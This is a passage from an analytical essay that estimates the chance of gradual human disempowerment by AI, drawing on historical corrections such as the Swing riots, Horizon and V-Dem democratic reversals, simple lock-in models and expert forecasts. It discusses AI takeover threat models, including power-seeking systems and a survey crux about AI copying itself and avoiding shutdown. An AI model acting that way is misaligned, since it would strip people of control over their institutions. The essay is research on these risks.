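People have also tried to stop replacement directly. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed knitting frames and cloth-finishing machines, mostly between 1811 and 1816. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and a court at York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that machine-breaking was often a way of bargaining with employers, and some of it in Nottinghamshire did raise wages for a while. But it didn't save the trades, and the Yorkshire croppers, who finished cloth by hand, had largely disappeared within a generation.

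Farm labourers did better in the Swing riots, which began in Kent in the summer of 1830 and spread across southern England. They wanted higher wages and an end to threshing machines, which took away their main winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes where farmers had adopted the machines, and found that riots were much more likely there. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they used how well the soil suited wheat, which made the machines worth buying but didn't depend on the labourers' anger. The results supported a causal link, provided that wheat-growing did not cause unrest in some other way.

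The courts had 19 rioters executed and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their 1969 history that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and they considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. The machines eventually came back, driven by steam.

The riots may have had more effect on politics. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had seen more rioting nearby were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform, and the new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act of 1832. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Protest can therefore change who makes the decisions even if it fails to stop a machine, but the change may come too late to help the protesters.

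### How often countries recover from a turn towards autocracy

These cases don't provide a rate of correction, but political scientists have calculated one for declines in democracy. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries and combines their answers into indices, including the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) used this index to find every substantial decline between 1900 and 2022 and counted how many were later reversed.

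A decline, or autocratization, has to start with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and total at least 0.10. It counts as reversed if an equally large rise begins within five years of its end. For example, Argentina fell from 0.49 to 0.27 after a military coup in 1962, then rose to 0.51 by 1964.

| Period | Finished declines | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1994 | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| Since the mid-1990s | 46 | 32 | 70% |
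| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% |

On average, a reversed decline lasted 2.9 years, the country stayed near its lowest point for 2.4 years, and the recovery took 3.7 years. Counting the years near the lowest point, undoing the decline took about twice as long as the decline itself. In 93% of the reversals, the country ended up about as democratic as before or more so. A journal version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), uses slightly newer data and puts the overall share of declines that were reversed at 52%.

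The 70% for recent decades leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. It may be too high, because quick reversals enter the count before slow failures do. The share would fall to 37% (32 out of 86) if all 40 ended badly and rise to 84% if they all ended well.

The dataset also mixes very different events. Denmark counts as a reversal because Germany occupied it in 1940 and the Allies liberated it, which is little evidence of whether Danes could have corrected their own institutions. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) notes that of the 68 cases in which countries returned to roughly their old level of democracy, 36 involved countries that were not democracies before or after. People gain little control when a harsh dictatorship becomes a milder one again.

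In the other direction, the five-year limit leaves out slow recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and fell in 1983, but the gap was six years, so it doesn't count. Chile under Pinochet doesn't count either, although Chileans voted him out in a referendum in 1988. The 48% therefore covers only fairly quick reversals, and the share of these losses that people eventually reversed must be higher.

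For comparison with gradual disempowerment, the most useful cases are the declines that began in democracies. There were 99 between 1900 and 2023, according to a January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, and democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them. But 46% ended in a recovery after the breakdown. In recent cases, courts, elections, mass protests and broad opposition coalitions contributed most to reversing declines, whereas legislatures could do very little once a decline had started. According to the brief, reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years, and no democracy has regained its old level after a longer decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

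Some of that could be a sorting effect rather than evidence of a closing window. Countries with strong courts and oppositions recover early, so those still declining after ten years are mostly the ones whose chances were poor from the start. Suppose half of all countries have a 30% chance of recovering each year and the other half have a 3% chance. After ten years, about 96% of the countries that haven't recovered belong to the second group. The average chance of recovery among countries still declining has fallen from 16.5% a year to about 4%, even though no country's own chance has changed.

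Bianchi and colleagues' main objection is that recoveries don't last. They checked whether countries that returned to democracy kept the level they had regained for at least five years. Before 1994, over 80% did. Since then, only two of about twenty have, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. In Zambia, for example, voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and his successor began with reforms but later restricted the opposition. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) say in *Democracy Report 2026* that Zambia is backsliding again. They count 44 countries becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 becoming more so.

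This is bad news for democracy, but it isn't evidence of lock-in, because in recent decades neither losses of popular control nor recoveries have been very stable. The data would have to show that such losses tend to last to support the strong version of the outcome.

### What rate the cases suggest

In the table, the third column runs from the start of the practice to public notice, and the fourth from notice to reversal.

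| Case | Harm | Time until noticed | Time until reversed | Who forced the change | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | 3 months | 3 years | Benefit recipients in court | Lives, trust in the state |
| Dutch childcare benefits | False fraud claims against tens of thousands of parents | About 3 years | 2 years | Ombudsman, journalists, two MPs, a lawyer | Homes, marriages, years with children |
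| Horizon | More than 900 convictions | 10 years | 6 years to end prosecutions, 12 to quash many convictions | Sub-postmasters in court, later the public | Lives, livelihoods, the ability to do without Horizon |
| CFCs | Damage to the ozone layer | About 45 years | 13 years to a treaty, 36 to a phase-out | Scientists and governments | Some ozone until about 2066 |
| Leaded petrol | Brain damage | 1 year | 97 years worldwide | Regulators, first in rich countries | Intelligence and health |
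| Human cloning | None known | Before any use | Not needed | Scientists and legislators | Nothing known |
| Fossil fuels | Global warming | Over a century | Not yet | Nobody so far | A stable climate, for centuries |
| Luddites | Lost trades | At once | Never | Nobody | The trades |
| Swing riots | Lost winter work | Within a few decades | Partly, within months | Rioters | The work, once steam threshing spread |
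| Turns towards autocracy | Lost political control | Varies | Recovery begins after about 5 years, in 48% of cases | Voters, courts, protesters, foreign armies | Often the stability of the democracy |

Excluding the last row, people eventually stopped the harm in five of the nine cases, prevented it in one, delayed it in one and failed in two. That is a fairly good record, but these are famous cases, so it would be a mistake to estimate a general success rate from them.

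The V-Dem figures are a better basis because they include the failures. A reasonable first estimate is that a society that has begun to lose political control has about a 50% chance of starting to recover within a decade, with a range of perhaps 40% to 70%. The figure is lower if only lasting corrections count. V-Dem reports that 8 of the 49 recent democratic declines with a known outcome, or 16%, stopped short of breakdown. About another 42% recovered after breakdown, and if only a tenth of those recoveries lasted five years, they add about 4 points, for a total of roughly 20%. This total mixes two sets of definitions, so it is only a rough guide.

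Orsland's chances would probably be near the lower end of either range. Most of the quicker corrections had an identifiable culprit, either a department that judges could overrule or a president whom voters could remove. The slowest involved a product that millions of people used. Orsland has no president to vote out, and the agents stayed in place when voters changed the government.

However, these rates are for a single decline. People who fail once can try again, so a model of the whole process has to include repeated attempts.

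### The cases nobody can see

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American bombers that had returned from missions. The places with few holes needed more armour, because planes hit there had tended not to come back. The historical record may be missing failures in the same way, because people who write about past dangers belong to societies that got through them.

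How much this matters depends on whether people who lost control could have left a record. Suppose the risk of a permanent, worldwide loss of control has been either 1% or 20% per century, and ten centuries have passed without one. The chance of that is 90% at the lower risk and 11% at the higher, so this history favours the lower risk by about 8 to 1. But if such a loss would have killed everyone, any surviving historian would see a history without one whichever risk was real, so it would not be evidence for either. If there was an even chance that people would have survived the loss and could write about it, the history would favour the lower risk by about 5 to 1.

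Gradual disempowerment is mostly a survivable loss. Orslanders in year 20 can read, write and look back on what happened to them. If something similar had happened to a past civilisation, its people could have recorded it, and we might well know. Survivorship bias therefore weakens historical evidence about extinction much more than evidence about a comfortable loss of control.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem in the history of smaller societies. The Taíno governed most of the large Caribbean islands in 1492, but Spanish conquest and disease ended their self-government within about fifty years. Many other peoples lost control of their lands in the same way and never regained it, and most of the surviving written accounts are by the conquerors. People who say that humanity has always corrected its mistakes are leaving out the societies that never recovered. V-Dem's data has less of this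 bias because it includes countries where democracy failed for good, but it starts in 1900, when colonial powers had already taken much of the world.

### Is AI a new kind of case?

The more serious objection is that every system in the table needed people to run it. If AI removes that need, and people's leverage with it, a century of recoveries may be a poor guide to the future. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the early 1980s. Railways had increased the demand for horses for decades, but tractors and lorries then replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

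The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however fast the technology improves. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. If they are right, the record of past cases applies to AI almost unchanged. History supports their point about slow adoption well. But electricity couldn't do the work of supervising, so its history can't show whether people would keep those jobs.

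One way to judge the objection is by how each correction came about. People who obtained it by withholding something, such as work or obedience, relied on leverage that AI may take away. The victims of Robodebt had nothing to withhold, because the government didn't need their labour and wanted to spend less on them. The same is largely true of the Dutch parents, and the Post Office could always replace its subpostmasters. These three groups won through courts, newspapers and elections, often after years of being ignored.

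In the Scottish Highlands, correction took more than a century. From the middle of the eighteenth century, landlords found that sheep paid better than tenants, and over the next hundred years they evicted tens of thousands of people. The tenants had little power over landlords who no longer wanted them. A rent strike and land occupations in the 1880s helped, as did the Reform Act of 1884, which gave many tenants the vote. In 1886 Parliament gave the remaining crofters secure tenure. People whom a local elite had stopped needing did get protection, but it came from a state that still had other reasons to listen to them, and it came too late for most of those evicted.

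These cases show that the objection goes too far if it treats all correction as bargaining. They don't refute it, because the judges, reporters and officials who helped were people too, as was the Fujitsu engineer who testified about Horizon. If AI agents had maintained the system, the court would have had to rely on their logs, which might have been more complete than the engineer's memory or might have left out what mattered.

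A rough calculation shows how large the discount might be. People reversed 48 of every 100 declines. Suppose half of those reversals depended on strikes, defecting soldiers or officials who refused orders, and the other half on courts, elections and the press. This even split is a guess, since nobody has classified V-Dem's cases this way. If AI removed half of the first group and left the second alone, 36 reversals would remain. If it removed all of the first group and a quarter of the second, 18 would remain. To bring the number close to zero, AI would have to disable courts and elections as well. That is the conclusion of the gradual disempowerment argument, so it can't be assumed when deciding how much of the record to ignore.

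The argument that AI is too new for past recoveries to be a guide applies equally to past failures, including the replacement of horses by engines. Someone who disregards the historical record for this reason should be more uncertain about whether correction will happen, not more confident that it will fail.

The discount should also grow over time. In year 1, people in Orsland still do nearly all the work, so the historical rate applies almost in full. By year 14, the ministry resembles the Post Office in the Horizon case, except that no one on its staff remembers how the work was done before.

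## Turning the argument into a probability

Past declines give a rough rate at which people win back lost control, and Orsland's ministry illustrates how that rate could fall as the people who knew the old system leave. A small model can combine the two. All its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often societies permanently lose control to AI, so it is mainly useful for finding which inputs most affect the probability.

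### A race between lock-in and correction

Suppose a country has begun to lose influence to AI systems, and that either people correct this or it locks in. Each outcome has a hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens given that neither has happened yet. Let the rate be 2% for lock-in and 10% for correction.

Out of 1,200 such countries, about 24 lock in during the first year and about 120 recover. Fewer countries are left the next year, but they divide in the same proportion, with one lock-in for every five recoveries. By the time every country has reached one ending or the other, about 200 of the 1,200 have locked in. If λ is the rate of lock-in and μ the rate of correction, the chance that lock-in comes first is

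λ/(λ + μ) = 2/(2 + 10) ≈ 17%.

The eventual probability of lock-in depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both processes ran at half the speed, it would still be 17%, so a slower loss of control is safer only if correction doesn't slow down with it. The probability of lock-in by a given date is lower, because some countries will have neither locked in nor recovered by then. After ten years, about 12% have locked in, 58% have recovered and 30% could still go either way.

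The correction rate has some basis in history. The first estimate from V-Dem's data, a 50% chance of starting to recover within a decade, is equivalent to about 7% a year. The range of 40% to 70% is equivalent to between 5% and 12% a year. If only lasting recoveries count, the chance is roughly 20% a decade, or about 2.2% a year, and the chance that lock-in comes first rises to 47%.

The 2% for lock-in has no such basis, because no country has yet experienced it. A reader who thinks it is ten times too high can use 0.2% instead, which reduces the 17% to 2%.

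### When the chance of correction shrinks

So far the rate of correction has stayed the same however long people wait. If skills fade and leverage disappears, it should fall. Suppose it starts at m and shrinks continuously at rate k, so that after t years it is m × exp(−kt). Added up over all future years, this comes to m/k, and the chance that correction never comes is

exp(−m/k).

With m at 10% a year, the result depends heavily on k:

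| Decay rate k | Time for the correction rate to halve | m/k | Chance that correction never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never halves | Infinite | 0% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.20 | 3.5 years | 0.5 | 61% |

If the rate never shrinks, people get unlimited chances at the same odds, and sooner or later one attempt works. If it shrinks, most of the chances come early. At k = 0.20, a country that starts with a 10% chance per year in year 1 has only about a 0.7% chance per year by year 14, when Orsland's voters finally demanded human officials. (The arithmetic is that of lock-in escape velocity, with people's chances shrinking instead of a government's risks.)

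The next table gives the chance that lock-in comes before correction when the rate of lock-in is constant and the correction rate again starts at 10% a year but shrinks over time.

| Yearly rate of lock-in | k = 0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 22% | 62% |
| 2% | 17% | 29% | 64% |
| 4% | 29% | 39% | 66% |

When correction decays quickly, the rate of lock-in hardly matters. Quadrupling it from 1% to 4% raises the answer only from 62% to 66%, because most countries that miss their early chances never get another good one, and even a slow process eventually locks them in. Changing k makes a large difference in every row, so most of the effort spent on this question should go into estimating how fast people lose the ability to take work back. Orsland's 200 officials practised in paying benefits by hand would have been so worthwhile because they would have lowered k directly.

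The rate could also rise. Davidson expects AI to help people understand and fix the problem, and if that made correction 5% more likely each year, the 17% would fall to about 13%. If the rate fell at the same speed, the 17% would rise to 29%, so an error in k can raise the probability by more than an equal error in the other direction would lower it.

It is hard to estimate k from history. Recoveries after ten years of decline are very rare in V-Dem's data, which could mean either rapid decay or that the countries with good prospects have already recovered. In the earlier example of that sorting effect, fitting a curve to the average recovery rates would give a k of about 0.14, even though the true value was zero. Measuring k would require following the same institutions over time and testing whether they could still do the work themselves.

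Someone who can't choose between two values of k should average the probabilities they produce, not the values themselves. If 0.05 and 0.20 seem equally likely, the chance that correction never comes is the average of 13.5% and 61%, or about 37%. Using the average k of 0.125 would give 45%.

### Relapse, many countries and half-measures

In the model, a country that corrects itself is safe forever, but few countries in V-Dem's data have been. Suppose Orsland recovers, relapses and has to run the race again, with a 17% chance of lock-in each time. The chance that it has locked in is 42% after three races and 60% after five. Unless people eventually make a correction that lasts, repeated recoveries only delay lock-in.

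The model also covers one country at a time. If ten countries ran the race independently, there would be an 84% chance that at least one locked in, which is the weak version of the outcome. The chance that all ten did, which is the strong version, would be about one in 60 million. But outcomes in real countries aren't independent. If there were even a 5% chance that some shared cause locked in all ten together, the chance of the strong version would be about 5%.

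Partial correction is harder to fit into the model. Suppose Orsland's parliament wins the right to audit the agents but not to replace them. Audits might catch problems early and halve the rate of lock-in, which would lower the 17% to 9%. They might also satisfy the public and halve the pressure for further correction, which would raise it to 29%. The model can't predict which would happen, but it does give a reason to check how any partial measure would affect later attempts at correction.

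Finally, all the figures above assume that a country has already started to lose influence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that happening has to halve them.

### The effect of the period

Small yearly chances add up. The earlier example of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over 30 years but 63% over 1,000. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should expect to end up in one over a long enough time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. They also consider the possibility that the chance of entering any of these states falls to almost nothing and stays there. They reply that something would have to keep the chance that low, and that this would already be a minimal kind of stability.

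The argument is convincing about the very long run, but it gives hardly any information about this century. It still works if the yearly chance of lock-in is one in a million. At that rate, lock-in is likely within a million years but has a 0.003% chance of happening within 30.

It also covers stability of any kind, including a democracy that nobody could ever overthrow and human extinction. The race formula applies here too. If each year the world has a 0.3% chance of settling permanently into an arrangement that keeps people in charge and a 0.1% chance of settling into one that excludes them, one or the other is certain to happen eventually, but the chance that the one excluding people comes first is only 25%.

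In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give a better argument for lock-in coming soon, one that doesn't depend on waiting. AGI could speed up invention and political conflict so much that people would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in power for the rest of their own lives might then have to make their institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had done that, further stability might take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting rivals to agree, though AI systems that enforce a compromise might help. On this argument, the yearly chance of lock-in jumps when AGI arrives.

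The chance of lock-in by a given year depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If the rate of lock-in were zero before AGI and 1% a year afterwards, the chance of lock-in by 2060 would be 22% if AGI arrived in 2035, but about 10% if it arrived in 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of a large panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so AI that replaced people in every job would presumably come later.

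The panel's dates may still be too late. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to reach a number is to break the story into steps, estimate the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He estimated the chance of six things happening by 2070:

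- People can build AI systems that plan well and outperform them at important tasks, at a price they can afford: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look worth using: 40%.
- Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
- This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone: 40%.
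- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His figures don't apply to Orsland, where the agents may have no aims of their own, but his method does. The following table applies it, again with illustrative numbers, to the middling version of the outcome, in which most people in countries producing over half the world's output have little influence by 2060.

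| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Doubter | In between | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paid work more cheaply than people, well before 2060 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Firms and governments use it for most of that work | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| People lose most of their influence over the economy and the state | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Attempts at correction fail up to 2060 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
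| All four | 1.2% | 8.4% | 30% |

The doubter and the believer never differ by more than 40 percentage points on a step, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of 25. Much of the disagreement between experts could come from moderate differences like these. Unlike a single number, the table also helps two people find the steps on which they disagree.

The method goes wrong when people estimate each step as if it were independent of the others. Suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In one, institutions are weak and each of four steps has an 80% chance. In the other, institutions are strong and each step has a 20% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of those together gives 6%. The right answer is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 21%. If the first three steps have happened, people are probably living in the world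 with weak institutions, so the fourth is much more likely than it seemed at the start. Carlsmith's instructions allow for this, but it takes some effort to imagine that three alarming things have already happened and then estimate the chance of a fourth.

The product is too high if the list leaves out a necessary step, and too low if it leaves out another route to the same outcome. For example, governments might hand over their armies and ministries while most people still had jobs, and the table doesn't count that possibility. A writer who wants a small number can usually get one by dividing the story into more steps, since four steps at 80% each give 41% and ten give 11%.

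A single guess is also a poor way to fill in the last row before the total, because people can try to correct the problem many times. The race model is better suited to that step, and its result can go straight into the table.

### What forecasters expect

None of the main published forecasts isolates gradual disempowerment. The closest is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures from the same panel that gave the dates for AGI, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports an estimate from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Paul Christiano, who described the "whimper" in 2019, gave his latest views in November 2026, in an interview (Patel,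 *Paul Christiano*, 2026) and in lectures quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

| Forecast | What counts | Probability | Does it cover a gradual loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Yes, mixed with everything else |
| Median expert on the panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Only if it kills people on that scale |
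| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% | Only if it ends in extinction |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Hardly, because of the date |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% | Hardly, because of the date |

The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The same paper reports that 241 language models, given the same question, mostly answered close to 10% and overwhelmingly named rogue AI as the main cause. Their agreement is weak evidence, since the models learned from much the same texts. But it suggests that people who write about this risk usually have rogue AI in mind, rather than AI gradually taking over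 institutions such as a benefits office.

The estimate also depends on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%, but people who come to such an event are already worried. Researchers may have the opposite bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

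The 2023 answers are also old for this field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That shows how worried they are, but not what probability they would give, because a person can want a slowdown over a 2% risk or a 60% one.

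The institute's panel would record no catastrophe in Orsland, because nobody dies there, but its figures are still informative about timing. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. These experts therefore seem to expect the danger to be greatest in the next few decades and then to decline, so a fixed yearly probability would summarize their view poorly.

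Some of the panel's other answers bear more directly on a gradual loss of control. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which would be fairly quick compared with past cases. The experts also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Some forecasters expected such warnings to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. But a gradual loss of control might produce no such warning, and blocking the release of a dangerous model would not replace the staff a ministry had already lost.

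On the other side, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that rapid AI progress would leave two of today's eight largest democracies under authoritarian rule by 2040. Authoritarian rule differs from AI control, but a country that had lost free elections would lack one of the main ways to correct either.

The institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022 with 169 people, whom Hadshar and the institute describe as 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The median expert on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups' records on shorter-term predictions give little help in deciding which to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025,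 and the two groups did about equally well.

MacAskill's estimate in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is broader. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, so he expects about a third of what is now undecided to be settled by 2100, for better or worse. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as a concentration of power among people, so those two together account for less than a sixth of today's variance. His estimate can't be converted into a probability of losing control, because a fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that everything gets settled or a certainty that some things do.

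Published estimates by individuals are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people define "doom" differently. It lists Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. The 46% figure is closer to the subject here because it includes ways of losing the future without a takeover.

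His warning in November 2026 was about takeover, which he defined as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. The definition doesn't require a sudden event, but he was talking about the next one to three years and about AI that improves so quickly that its developers lose control of it. He also doubted that governance was mature enough for people to notice in time and respond, which would be just as much of a problem if AI took control gradually.

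A high risk of sudden takeover makes gradual lock-in less likely, because sudden takeover may happen first. Suppose sudden takeover has a rate of 10% a year, roughly Christiano's figure for the coming year, and that correction would prevent both kinds of loss. With gradual lock-in still at 2% and correction at 10%, the chance that gradual lock-in comes first falls from 17% to 2/22, or 9%, while the chance that people lose control either way rises to 55%. Someone who finds Christiano's warning convincing should therefore be more worried about AI overall, but should think it less likely that people will lose control the way Orsland did.

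## Deciding which evidence should change the estimate

Suppose that, based on these models and forecasts, someone assigns a 10% probability to the middling version of the outcome, in which most people in countries producing over half the world's output have little influence by 2060. They then read that American workers now receive less than half of the country's income. How much they should change their estimate depends on how much more likely this news was if people are going to lose control than if they aren't.

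### Likelihood ratios

Imagine 1,000 worlds that look like ours today. People lose control by 2060 in 100 of them. Some piece of evidence turns up in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. The evidence is three times as probable if people lose control (60%) as if they don't (20%), so its likelihood ratio is three. Someone who sees it must be in one of the 240 worlds where it turns up. People lose control in 60 of those, so the credence rises from 10% to 25%.

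If the evidence doesn't turn up, only the other 760 worlds are still possible. People lose control in 40 of them, or about 5%. The evidence is absent in 40% of the worlds where people lose control and 80% of the worlds where they don't, so the likelihood ratio of not seeing it is 1/2.

Odds make the calculation quicker:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%, and multiplying them by 1/2 gives 1 to 18, or about 5%.

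In this example, the estimate has a 24% chance of rising to 25% and a 76% chance of falling to 5%, which averages to about the original 10%. Someone who expects every piece of news to make them more worried has therefore made a mistake. Either they should already be more worried, or they are misreading the news.

People can also agree on how strong a piece of evidence is without their estimates moving closer together. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 3% and a believer's from 50% to 75%, so the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 72.

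We have to estimate these ratios by asking what each side would have predicted, and it is much easier to answer honestly before we know the result.

Some events are weak evidence because both sides expect them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) contains a believer's forecast that elections will continue for decades while their substance disappears. Sceptics also expect elections to continue. If a believer gives a 97% chance that the large democracies will still hold elections on schedule in 2040, and a sceptic gives 99%, the likelihood ratio is 0.98. Seeing those elections would lower a 10% credence to 9.8%. Knowing whether a change of government still changed the budget would be more informative.

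Prosperity should also change few people's estimates. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth, which could hide the loss of influence, and most sceptics expect AI to make countries richer too. However, a believer who would become more confident after a crash must become at least slightly less confident if no crash comes.

The opposite mistake is to count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a reader gives the news about wages a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their estimate from 10% to 18%. If they read four articles about it and apply the ratio each time, they reach 64%. This is easy to do by accident with statistics that share a cause. If better coding models lead to both more AI-written software and fewer junior programmers, the second figure adds little to the first. Its likelihood ratio has to reflect how surprising it still is to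 someone who knows the first.

### What divides worried and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment to find evidence that would bring people who were worried about AI and sceptics closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people from each group, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs with people from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

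The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

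Single questions could still change individuals' estimates a lot. For at least half of each group, the researchers found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In their example of a question this informative, a worried participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might think some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would fall to about 6%, and if it didn't, their estimate would rise to about 30%.

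The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects.

That last finding applies only partly to gradual disempowerment, because the study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A rich country whose people had no say would not count, and wages have more to do with that outcome than with extinction. In a more relevant question, the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. Many sceptics therefore seem to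 doubt that this will happen soon more than they doubt that it will happen at all, so evidence about speed ought to matter more to them than to someone who thinks AI will never get that far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports that both sides would also learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This is sensible if the peers have learned something new. But if ten forecasters change their estimates because an eleventh did, all eleven changes should count as one piece of evidence.

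One commenter on the summary suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because it predicts a break with the past, whereas sceptics can point to history. Another replied that this was probably right, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good track records was a strong sign that this argument was too weak. Both points are fair, but needing a long argument doesn't make it more reliable.

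People do change their minds over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute had its current panel rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved. Their forecasts could still change further. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

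### A search for better questions

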